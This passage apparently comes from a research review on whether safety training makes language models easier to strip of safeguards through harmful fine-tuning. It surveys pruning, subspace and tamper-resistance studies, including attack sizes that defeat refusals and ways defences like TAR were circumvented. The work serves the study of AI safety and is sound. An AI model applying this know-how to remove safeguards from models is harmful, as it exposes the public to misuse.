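| Mistral-7B, base | 18% | – |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | 90% | 40% |
| OLMo-3-7B, base | 47% | – |
| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after DPO | 98% | 94% |
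| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

The test requests came from the same collection as the requests used for pruning, which is probably one reason Llama's 97% reduction here is so much larger than its reduction on new requests.

Llama fits the claim that safety training increases separability, but Qwen doesn't, because its base model was already as separable as its aligned one. The researchers suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included examples of refusals, since the base model refused or gave a warning in 48% of its responses before pruning. That may be right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because an intermediate version of OLMo refused or warned almost as often (45%), and pruning reduced its harm by only 55%.

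The OLMo copies are more informative because they show one model at successive stages. With refusals left in place, separability rose throughout training. With refusals disabled, pruning the copy from the supervised stage reduced harm by 39%, less than the base model's 47% in the easier test. Pruning had mostly strengthened the supervised copy's tendency to refuse, whereas from the DPO stage on it impaired the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Mistral, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, resembles the supervised copy in that pruning looked effective until the researchers disabled its refusals.

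Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the effect of alignment from that of further training in general without a controlled experiment. They also leave open whether DPO itself or something else about the DPO stage drives the change. A controlled experiment could run that stage twice from the same copy of OLMo, once with the preference pairs about safety and once without them. Comparing OLMo with Mistral is a poor substitute because the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

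The separation also depends on model size. Among aligned Qwen models, harmful answers couldn't be separated from general ability in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and could be separated in the 7-billion-parameter model only with a significant loss of accuracy. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were the most separable. Safety training alone is therefore not enough to create the separation, and experiments on very small models may miss it.

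In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when safety material entered the training: at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. The material included harmful web pages rewritten with warnings and context, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In some runs, a tag also marked harmful passages. They measured how well the models distinguish harmful text, rather than how they produce it, by training a simple classifier to tell safe from harmful web text using the models' internal states. The classifier worked best when the safety material had been present from the start, but without the tags the advantage was slight. An earlier start also meant more safety material, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

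### Recognising, refusing and producing

Other studies have found that base models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) found individual neurons in four Qwen3 base models that largely separate the two. It suggests that alignment connects this existing signal to refusal rather than creating it. If Qwen's pretraining text does contain refusals, these models don't cleanly represent a model before safety training.

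In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from other model families that most of the separation comes from pretraining and that safety training increases it only slightly. They trained linear classifiers on models' internal states and measured how often a classifier scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The rate was 91–94% on three base models and 95–98% on the aligned models made from them. A classifier that only counted the words in the prompts reached 83–85%, so much of the difference between the prompts is in their vocabulary.

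Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a part of the weights that deals with safety alone, and didn't find one. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights to get the update that alignment had made:

$$\Delta_A = W_A - W_0.$$

They split this update into directions and ranked them by how much of the change each accounted for. The leading directions span a *subspace*, a smaller space within the space of all possible weight changes. If that subspace were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should change the weights within it more than useful fine-tuning does.

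The researchers fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics and, separately, on harmful answers. Both updates lay in the subspace to the same extent. Keeping only the part of the mathematics update in the subspace improved mathematics more than keeping a comparable part along random directions. Doing the same with the harmful update made the model more harmful than random directions did, though sometimes only slightly. In one comparison, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 out of 5 for harmfulness with the subspace and about 3.55 with random directions.

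Ponkshe and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on mathematics mixed with some harmful answers, and removed the part of the update that lay in the subspace. The models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. The researchers conclude that the leading directions are those in which a model learns most effectively, whatever it is learning. They got similar results when they built the subspace from safety training alone instead of from general alignment.

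These results can all be true because recognising a harmful request, refusing it and writing a harmful answer are different things. A base model was trained on a lot of text about crime, medicine and abuse, so it is no surprise that its internal states distinguish a question about poisoning someone from a question about cooking. This distinction doesn't show whether the weights it would use to *answer* the first question are separable from its other weights.

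After Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for producing harmful answers, the models could still identify harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Any two of the sets of weights for producing, refusing, detecting and explaining harm shared at most about 3% of their combined weights. In Llama, the researchers could remove the ability to produce harmful answers separately, but they couldn't remove the ability to detect harmful requests without also wrecking the model's language and factual knowledge.

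The weights for producing harmful answers, though few, are also spread across more layers than the refusal weights. Pruning refusal weights in only five to seven consecutive layers removed refusals as effectively as pruning them throughout the model. For harmful answers, pruning had to cover half of Llama's layers to work as well as full pruning, and in the two Qwen models no consecutive half was enough.

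That scattering helps explain why Ponkshe and colleagues found no safety subspace. They looked for a small number of directions, each of which can change millions of weights together, whereas pruning selects individual weights. If only 1,000 entries in a large matrix matter, and each lies in a different row and column, they make up a tiny share of the matrix but take 1,000 directions to describe. A search for a few leading directions would miss them. The smaller models in the subspace study may also have been less separable, as the smaller Qwen models were under pruning.

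Ponkshe and colleagues report that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping internal patterns, yet simple classifiers separate the two kinds of prompt well. These findings are also compatible. For example, two round clouds of points can sit side by side on a sheet of paper. Both spread in the same two directions, so comparing those directions shows no difference, but a vertical line between the clouds separates nearly all the points.

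Safety training therefore doesn't seem to create a model's ability to recognise harm, but it may well isolate the production of harmful answers, at least in larger models and from the DPO stage on.

### From separability to attack cost

Even if safety training isolates the weights that produce harmful answers, that wouldn't necessarily make harmful fine-tuning easier. Separability under pruning measures how much general ability a model loses when someone removes a harmful ability, but an attacker who wants harmful answers has no reason to remove those weights.

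Two models could refuse equally firmly even if one depends critically on 50,000 weights to produce harmful answers and the other on a billion. Refusal training has left those weights working in both models, so an attacker only has to stop the refusals. If that takes 50 examples in the first model, the larger number of weights in the second is no reason to expect it to take more there. The number of weights would matter only if the attacker had to rebuild the harmful ability.

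Separability might even help the defender, who can remove a concentrated ability with little damage to the rest of the model. A defender might also strengthen the changes that safety training made. *LoX* (2025) proposes doing this by adding more of the alignment update's leading directions to the weights, so that safety better survives fine-tuning. If Ponkshe and colleagues are right about those directions, this would strengthen other behaviour as well as safety.

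*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) argues that concentration can make a safeguard easier to damage. It studied guard models, which judge whether other models' inputs and outputs are safe. Harmless fine-tuning damaged guard models more severely than earlier studies had found for general-purpose models, and the paper attributes this to the guard models' concentrated internal representation of safety. However, this argument is about a concentrated safeguard, whereas Orgad and colleagues found concentration in the harmful ability. The comparison also spans different studies and kinds of model, so something other than concentration could explain the greater damage.

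To test whether fine-tuning could restore what they had pruned, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned and unpruned models on 30 harmful examples and measured harm again. The pruned models recovered much of their ability to give harmful answers, which suggests that the underlying knowledge had survived in other weights. But the recovery was incomplete, and some answers had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful response without any usable content.

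StrongREJECT scores often failed to reflect this difference. When asked for a poem praising genocide, a pruned model condemned genocide, yet its answer scored as more harmful (0.47) than that of the unpruned model, which complied (0.36). The researchers therefore had another model rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to someone with harmful intentions. For this test, they also supplied the first words of each answer. The unpruned models had a median rating of 9, while the pruned models produced many more answers rated between 1 and 4.

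This result measures how harmful the model ends up, not how much fine-tuning the attack needs. Pruning also damages a model, so even comparing the amount of fine-tuning needed wouldn't show what happens when safety training makes an intact model more separable.

### Where the damage goes

A more direct test is to find the layers on which refusal depends and check whether protecting them stops an attack. Jungseob Lee and colleagues did this with six aligned models, which almost never refused after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model alongside the original and replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state at one layer with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B, this began to restore refusals at around layer 15 to 17 of 32. The later layers could therefore still produce a refusal when given the original model's internal state, which suggested that the important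 damage was in the earlier layers.

The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with Llama's first 18 layers frozen, and the model still refused at most 1% of harmful requests. In this newly damaged model, refusals returned only when the replacement was made at layer 27 or 28. The fine-tuning had damaged layers that the first attack hadn't needed to change. The other five models also stopped refusing almost entirely. However, a second classifier classified fewer of their answers as unsafe than after the unrestricted attack, partly because many answers came with warnings.

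Freezing the layers did help against smaller amounts of harmful data. Llama still refused harmful requests after fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, but not after 25. When 5% of otherwise harmless fine-tuning data was harmful, it refused 74–92% of harmful requests, but at 15% it refused only 8–14%. Freezing could therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it could not stop an attacker who can choose the data. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern when they froze individual safety-relevant weights.

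The models' recognition of harm largely survived the attack. A classifier trained on the original Llama-3.1-8B still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 89–99.7% of the time in the damaged versions. Across all six models after 100 harmful examples, the range was 75–99.5%. But the scores had often shifted as a group, so the classifier's original threshold between harmful and harmless no longer worked. *Q-realign* (2026) reports instead that fine-tuning markedly blurs the separation between the two kinds of prompt. The results may differ partly because of how separation was measured, since two groups can move much closer together before their ranking changes.

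*Safety Anchor* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the size of the gap between acceptable and unacceptable internal states shows how much fine-tuning an attack needs. It describes a model trained on harmful examples while its internal states were kept close to those of the original. The harmful behaviour returned even though the states had moved less than they do in harmless fine-tuning.

### Comparing models before an attack

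If separability makes safeguards easier to remove, measuring it beforehand should help predict which models will lose them most easily. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a score for this purpose in *Skin-Deep*. At each layer, it measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along a direction that alignment has emphasised. It gives more weight to later layers and less to directions close to the known refusal direction. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on harmless instructions. Among the five that were safe to begin with, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest score. After 200 examples, it complied with 68% of harmful requests on average, while the other four complied with all of them.

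With only five models, the lowest score would match the lowest compliance by chance one time in five. Gemma also complied with every harmful request after some of the smaller amounts of training, so it wasn't necessarily harder to attack. It scored lower largely because its directions were closer to the refusal direction, not because its separation was weak. Its harmful and harmless prompts were about as far apart as Qwen-2.5-7B's (2.88 against 2.97, in units of the spread within each group). The researchers call the result an association and do not offer the score as a forecast.

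Sam and colleagues trained their own models, so their results give stronger evidence about cause. Introducing safety material at the start of pretraining produced the clearest separation between safe and harmful text. But after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the safest models in ordinary use were those that had first seen the material after 20% of pretraining. The models that had seen it from the start were safest only when text was generated with a method that discards continuations the model itself is likely to tag as harmful. Better separation therefore helped when the defender used this method, but gave no clear advantage or disadvantage otherwise.

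*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) provides the closest measurement of how much harmful fine-tuning an attack needs. It compares ordinary models with specially constructed ones that it calls "dissociated". The dissociated models initially complied with fewer harmful requests, yet harmful fine-tuning brought them to 80% compliance by the first check, after five training steps. The comparison models needed an average of 10 steps for Gemma, 17 for Llama and 25 for Qwen. The dissociated models also became compliant sooner when the attack used harmful data unlike the examples used to construct them. Models that look equally safe can therefore differ several-fold in how much harmful fine-tuning they withstand because of an internal difference. That difference was built in on purpose here, so ordinary safety training may not produce it.

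Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, produced a similar difference by varying the models' training history. They gave one copy of each of three Qwen1.5 base models safety training on 1,000 examples. They trained a second copy on harmful answers before giving it the same safety training. Both copies then complied with almost no harmful requests, but the same harmful fine-tuning raised compliance faster at first in the copy that had already been trained on harmful answers. Before this fine-tuning, the researchers had translated the models' internal states into lists of 20 likely words and counted the words that named harmful aims or methods. The copies first trained on harmful answers had more of these words on average, though even the largest difference for a model was about a tenth of a word per list.

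That count measures how readily harmful ideas come up inside a model, not how separable its harmful behaviour is. The faster loss of safety also fits the rehearsal priming that Huang and colleagues found, in which a model relearns something faster the second time. Both copies had the same safety training, so the amount of safety training cannot explain why one was easier to corrupt.

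## Whether more safety training lowers the cost of an attack

Researchers can test the paradox directly by attacking a base model and its aligned version in the same way. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues did this for eight pairs of open models and got opposite results for two model families. Other researchers have varied the amount of safety training, which is a better test, but they measured how harmful the models became rather than how much harmful fine-tuning that took.

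### Eight pairs of models

TamperBench covers 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Eight are base models, and eight are the *post-trained* versions that their developers released. Post-training is everything a developer does after pretraining, so it includes training for helpfulness as well as safety. The other five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers modified to resist tampering.

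Hossain and colleagues tampered with each model in nine ways. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful material in various forms, two fine-tune it on harmless text, and one leaves the weights alone and manipulates the model's internal representation of the prompt. Training settings that work on one model can fail on another and make it look resistant, so they ran an automated search of 40 trials for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, 6,720 trials in all. From each search they kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score, as long as the model had lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

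Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. The test offers ten choices per question, so this model did little better than guessing, and its harmful answers would probably have been of little use.

Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The average over the malicious attacks separates the pairs better. Post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base model 0.84. Hossain and colleagues also scored the responses with a second, lightweight grading model, which gave lower scores but the same pattern. These are the second grader's averages:

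| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training was associated with less harm in Qwen3 and more harm in Llama-3 at every size. The components of the StrongREJECT score give some idea why. After the malicious attacks, post-trained Qwen3-4B still refused 15% of harmful requests, compared with 9% for its base model, and its answers were slightly less specific and less convincing. Putting these averages into the StrongREJECT formula reproduces the scores of 0.76 for the post-trained model and 0.84 for the base model. By that calculation, about two thirds of the gap comes from the extra refusals and the rest from the poorer answers.

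Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base model both refused 10% of requests. The instruction-tuned model gave slightly better answers, which added only about 0.01 to its score on the original rubric. The gap was larger at 1B, where the instruction-tuned model gave more specific answers and refused less often (12% of requests, against 20% for the base model). Some of the base model's refusals may have been failures to answer. When the researchers read ten of its responses after one attack, they found no refusals, but seven responses began by continuing the user's prompt, and two of those never answered it.

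Base models have other traits that distort the comparison. Before any tampering, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 and its base model only 0.31, most likely because the base model followed instructions poorly. Four of the ten responses that the researchers read were incoherent. Qwen3-4B-Base refused four of ten harmful requests before tampering, so it is a poor substitute for a model that has never learned to refuse. That result fits Orgad and colleagues' suspicion that Qwen's pretraining text contains refusals.

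So neither result shows whether *safety* training made the attacks easier or harder. Llama's higher scores could come entirely from training in helpfulness, since StrongREJECT rewards better answers. Qwen3's lower scores could mean that some safety training survived, or could come from something else in a training recipe that isn't public. Because of the same lack of information, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how models decline requests, ran its main experiments on base models that its researchers trained themselves.

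TamperBench also doesn't settle how much effort the attacks need. Its search could vary the length of training, but it maximized harm rather than minimizing the training needed to reach a given level of harm. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a model's average over several attacks reflects how much searching an attacker might have to do, but finding an attack that works is only part of the effort. These averages were all between 0.82 and 0.85 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so there was little room for a difference to show.

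### Harm scores that mislead

All these comparisons rely on an automatic grader to judge answers from models that fine-tuning may have damaged. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues tested how reliable such judgements are (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models on five harmless datasets, then asked each model 1,840 harmful questions from four safety benchmarks. They also measured how well the models had learned the new task and how coherent their answers were.

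Two of the datasets call for answers of a single letter or word. Models trained on them often answered the harmful questions that way too, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the harmfulness rate rose from 27% to 49% for the most accurate version of Qwen3-4B and from 7% to 36% for Qwen3-8B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that these ratings reflected lost capability rather than lost safety. StrongREJECT tends to err the other way because it gives low scores to vague or incoherent answers. The measured success of an attack that badly damages a model could therefore depend heavily on which grader is used.

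The measures also gave different results for coherent answers. Models trained on ordinary instructions complied more often than they gave harmful answers, because a response can be safe without being a refusal. In the smallest model, compliance rose during training while harmfulness fell. Results also depended on the questions asked. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on one benchmark and less safe on another.

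The result can also depend on when the model is tested. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the training data and then fell, so an experimenter who tests only the final model may miss the point at which harmfulness crossed a threshold.

Even a simple count of training examples can mislead if the datasets differ in some superficial way. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. Forty examples of good advice seemed to undo the misbehaviour, and the second round of bad advice didn't bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice did bring the misbehaviour back, and most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared. The number of examples an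 attack on a safety-trained model seems to need could likewise depend on something as trivial as whether the harmful answers are as long as the model's refusals.

### Varying the amount of safety data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing the boldest claim, although its main question was whether safety data protects less well when it resembles the data used for later fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-2 base models on the same 52,000 helpful conversations, mixed with different numbers of safe responses to harmful requests. They then fine-tuned every model on the same 100 harmful examples. The table gives the share of responses to harmful requests that a classifier judged harmful. For the middle two rows, the researchers picked the safety examples at random.

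| Safety examples | 7B before attack | 7B after | 13B before attack | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63% | 75% | 71% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 76% | 29% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 7% | 67% | 11% | 78% |
| about 7,700 | 3% | 64% | 9% | 73% |

The 7B model trained with the most safety data lost the most safety. Its share of harmful responses rose by 61 points, compared with 12 points for the model trained with no safety data, but it still ended up the safest of the four.

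Testing only one attack size can't show exactly how many harmful examples an attack needs, but it does put limits on the number. At a 70% threshold, 100 harmful examples were enough for the 7B models trained with no safety data or with 1,000 safety examples, but too few for the other two. More safety data therefore raised the number needed at this threshold. At 50%, the model without safety data was over the threshold from the start, and all three safety-trained models had crossed it by the end, so the experiment can't rank those three.

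This is the reverse of what Ji and colleagues found. Their models ended up less safe after more safety training. Those models had no separate training in helpfulness, whereas Hsiung and colleagues' models were all trained on the same conversations. This makes it more plausible that training in answering questions, rather than safety training itself, caused Ji and colleagues' result. The studies differ in other ways too, so this is only a likely explanation.

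The kind of safety data sometimes mattered as much as the amount. The 13B model ended at 89% when its 1,000 safety examples were those most similar to the harmful data, and at 78% when they were the least similar. That 11-point gap is larger than the nine-point gap between using no safety data and using the full set. The choice of examples made no difference in the 7B model.

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions gave a less consistent result, and a little safety training seems to have been worse than none. The 13B model ended at 50% with no safety data, 59% with 1,000 examples, 53% with 5,000 and 38% with the full set.

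Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a similar hump in models that already had commercial safety training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on zero, 256 or about 10,000 extra refusals, then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions from either Alpaca or Dolly. The table gives the rate of harmful responses afterwards, averaged over two runs.

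| Fine-tuned on | Llama: no extra | Llama: 256 | Llama: 10,000 | Qwen: no extra | Qwen: 256 | Qwen: 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from Alpaca | 75% | 86% | 60% | 64% | 72% | 68% |
| 100 from Dolly | 67% | 71% | 65% | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| 5,000 from Alpaca | 71% | 75% | 68% | 58% | 69% | 58% |

The models with 256 extra refusals started at 0%, compared with 6–7% for the unmodified models, yet they ended up the most harmful in all six comparisons. So for some thresholds, a small amount of extra safety training made these models easier to corrupt. This is probably the best evidence for the paradox from ordinary fine-tuning. With 10,000 extra refusals, the effect mostly vanished or reversed. The larger amount also seems to have had a more lasting effect. When the researchers wrote the start of a refusal for the damaged Llama models to continue, the model with 256 extra refusals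 still gave harmful responses 35% of the time, compared with only 2% for the model with 10,000.

The cause of the hump is unclear. Huang and colleagues' theory would allow for it if repeated training on a few stock refusals had narrowed the model's refusals, but 10,000 refusals from the same source might be expected to narrow them too. The hump also depends on the fine-tuning method. With low-rank fine-tuning on 100 examples, the 256 extra refusals made Llama worse (25% against 2%) but Qwen slightly better (0.1% against 4.5%).

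Some of these models would also be of little use to an attacker. Unmodified Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 69% to 55% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A 10% limit on lost accuracy, like TamperBench's, would exclude both results. Qwen lost much less accuracy after 100 examples and still showed the hump, so damage to the model alone doesn't explain it.

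Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three finished chat models on seven everyday tasks and report that models with weaker initial safety lost more of it. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral gave harmful responses to 65.5% of requests in one test, compared with 13% for Llama 3 and 10% for Qwen2.5. Mistral's safety then deteriorated substantially even at a cautious learning rate. This runs against the paradox, but the three models come from different makers and differ in too many ways to show that their safety training was responsible.

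### The case against a general effect

These results give sceptics grounds to doubt that more safety training makes a model easier to attack. Developers put far more safety training into commercial models than researchers put into small experiments, so if safety training reliably helped attackers, post-trained models should be easier to corrupt than their base models in every family. But the results for Qwen3 and Llama-3 go in opposite directions, and the gap between the 8B Llama models is tiny. When Hsiung and colleagues kept the helpfulness data fixed and added safety data, the models with the most safety data were the safest after the attack. Huang and colleagues found that longer safety training made no lasting difference to safety.

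The evidence on the other side is easier to discount. Practice at answering questions may explain Ji and colleagues' result, and Zhou and colleagues' reversal involves no harmful fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues used harmless data, and the effect they found mostly disappeared with a larger dose.

This is a strong case against a large effect in every model, but a weaker one against an effect that appears only with some amounts of safety training or some kinds of safety data, as the hump suggests.

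No published experiment seems to have varied only the amount of safety training and measured how many examples or steps an attack needs to reach a fixed level of harm. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* counted the steps to 80% compliance, but it compared models built in different ways, not models with different amounts of safety training.

### An experiment that would decide it

The experiment should start from one base model whose pretraining text is public, so the experimenters can check how many refusals it contains. The model should have at least 7 or 8 billion parameters, because Orgad and colleagues found little separability in smaller models.

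The experimenters would train copies of this model on identical helpfulness data plus 0, 250, 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 safety examples. They would add harmless questions and answers to the smaller sets so that every copy got the same amount of training. The copies trained on few safety examples would show whether the hump is real, and those trained on many would show what happens when a developer continues safety training after refusal already looks complete. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), three of the four models tested made most of their gains within the first 2,000 safety examples.

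The safety data should also come in several kinds, such as one stock refusal, refusals in many styles, and safe answers that aren't refusals. OpenAI has already built two models that differed only in whether their safety training taught them to refuse or to give a safe answer (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other training data.

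Next comes the attack, at many sizes from a handful of harmful examples to several thousand. As in TamperBench, the experimenters would search for the best training settings separately for each model. Let $M$ be a copy trained on $d$ safety examples of kind $k$, and $M_{t,s}$ the same copy after fine-tuning on $t$ harmful examples with settings $s$. With $f$ for harm and $u$ for general ability, the attack cost is

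$$A_\phi(d,k) = \min\{\,t : f(M_{t,s}) > \phi \ \text{ and } \ u(M_{t,s}) \ge 0.9\,u(M) \ \text{ for some } s\,\}.$$

The experimenters should report this for several thresholds $\phi$, report refusals and answer quality separately, and read a sample of the answers themselves.

Measuring instead how far harm rises from each model's starting point would bias the comparison towards the paradox, because models with more safety training start out less harmful and so have more room to get worse. By that measure, Hsiung and colleagues' most thoroughly trained 7B model looks five times as fragile as the one with no safety data, although it ended up safer. Yang and colleagues could use the measure fairly in *DANGERLENS* because their paired models started out almost equally safe.

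The experimenters could use a second, harmless fine-tuning task as a control. They could teach every copy an unrelated habit, such as answering in verse, and count the examples it takes. If the models with more safety training also need fewer examples to learn the habit, they are simply easier to train, and a distinction between good and bad does not explain the result.

The copy trained without safety data has an attack cost of zero at any threshold it already exceeds. The paradox can therefore appear only at higher thresholds, or as a drop in cost from one amount of safety training to a larger one. If the cost rises with the first amount and then levels off, safety training is probably only a small safeguard. If the cost depends mostly on the kind of safety data, Huang and colleagues' emphasis on narrow refusals seems right. Attacking the untouched base model as well would show whether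 the finished aligned models have a lower attack cost than the model they came from.

Three kinds of safety data at four doses each, plus the copy with no safety data, make 13 combinations. Training each combination three times to allow for chance, and adding the base model, would give 40 models. Attacking each model at ten attack sizes, with ten settings per size, would take 4,000 runs, well under the 6,720 trials that Hossain and colleagues ran for TamperBench.

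## Whether safety training can be made costly to undo

Developers can try to make safety training harder to undo without settling why it is fragile. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to increase *tamper resistance*, the degree to which safeguards survive changes to a model's weights or internal states. Most of these methods are based on one of the explanations above, so their results are also evidence about those explanations.

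If the weights are open, the defence has to be built into the model before anyone downloads it. That rules out methods such as Qi and Panda's penalty on changes to the first few tokens. The model also has to stay useful, so overwriting its weights with random numbers would not be an acceptable defence, even though it would defeat every attack.

### Attacking the model during training

The most direct approach is to simulate attacks while the developer is still training the model, and to adjust the weights until those attacks fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

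$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The first loss is low if the attacked model is still safe, and the second is low if the model that the developer will release still handles ordinary text well. The two $\lambda$s set how much each goal counts. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering, and then repeats these steps:

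1. Fine-tune a copy of the current weights briefly on harmful material.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become, and work out which small change to its weights would make it safer.
3. Average these changes over several simulated attacks and apply the result to the original weights.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the model's predictions and internal states on harmless text stay much as they were.

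Applying the copy's correction to the original weights is an approximation. An exact calculation would require tracing how each original weight affected the whole simulated attack, which may not be feasible for a large model.

The choice of safety loss matters a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results from making the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible than from making the attacker's own loss as high as possible. Training for uncertain predictions eventually held back the simulated attack for its full length. When they instead maximized the attacker's loss, it rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell as usual.

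TAR doesn't depend on any one explanation of fragility, but it most closely addresses the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe. It is meant to find a starting point from which further training does not quickly return the model to its earlier behaviour.

Its main experiments concern knowledge rather than refusal. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to fail multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons, where guessing would score 25%. They then fine-tuned it in 24 to 26 ways to bring that knowledge back.

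| Subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | Best other defence after attacks | Other knowledge: no defence / TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% / 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% / 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% / 60.7% |

TAR held up far better than the other methods in these tests, but on other subjects its biology version lost about 30% of the original model's advantage over random guessing.

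TAR made refusal only slightly harder to remove. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack.

### What a second team found

In the first version of their paper, the TAR team claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on 28 attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked that claim for the biology version in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They reran three of the original attacks five times each with the TAR team's code and released model, changing only the random seed, which determines chance events such as the order of the examples. The TAR team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about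 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60%, not far below the undefended model's score.

An attack that works only some of the time takes more training steps on average than one that always works. If each run takes $t$ steps and succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker needs $t/p$ steps on average, so a success rate of one in five multiplies the number of steps by five. The added compute is modest when a single run takes very little.

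Averaging also made TAR look stronger than it was. Of the 28 attacks, 20 were variations on one method with the same data, and only two were of the most effective kind, which largely broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks leave a model at 30% and two bring it back to 68%, the average is about 33%. That looks like success, even though an attacker needs only one attack that works.

Qi and colleagues then examined why TAR stopped some attacks and not others. In the failed attacks, the loss jumped during the first few steps because the updates were enormous, and the researchers suspect that these updates wrecked the model. When they ran a steadier attack that avoided the jump, the loss fell smoothly and most of the knowledge returned every time. So TAR seems to have protected the model mostly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, not by making the knowledge unrecoverable.

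TAR also had not removed the weapons-related knowledge. Fine-tuning on the harmless biology text that TAR was supposed to preserve restored much of the model's accuracy on weapons-related questions. An early version of the TAR model scored no better than guessing on the standard test, but above 45% when the same questions were asked in an ordinary chat format. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

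In the revised paper, which thanks Qi and several co-authors for discussions, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. They acknowledge that TAR works less well against attacks unlike those used in training, but reply that developers can patch such gaps, as the paper does for one example. This is a fair defence of TAR as a line of research, but it is less help to a developer who has already published a model, because a patch can't reach copies already downloaded.

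### Scrambling harmful internal states

If safety training leaves harmful abilities intact and adds only a small control, a defender can target the abilities themselves. RepNoise, from the same group as *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, trains the model to push its internal states for harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer. This is meant to remove the information, so that an attacker can't easily restore it. *Circuit breakers* train the model to turn its internal states for harmful material at right angles to what they were before. A model that starts a harmful answer should then produce nonsense.

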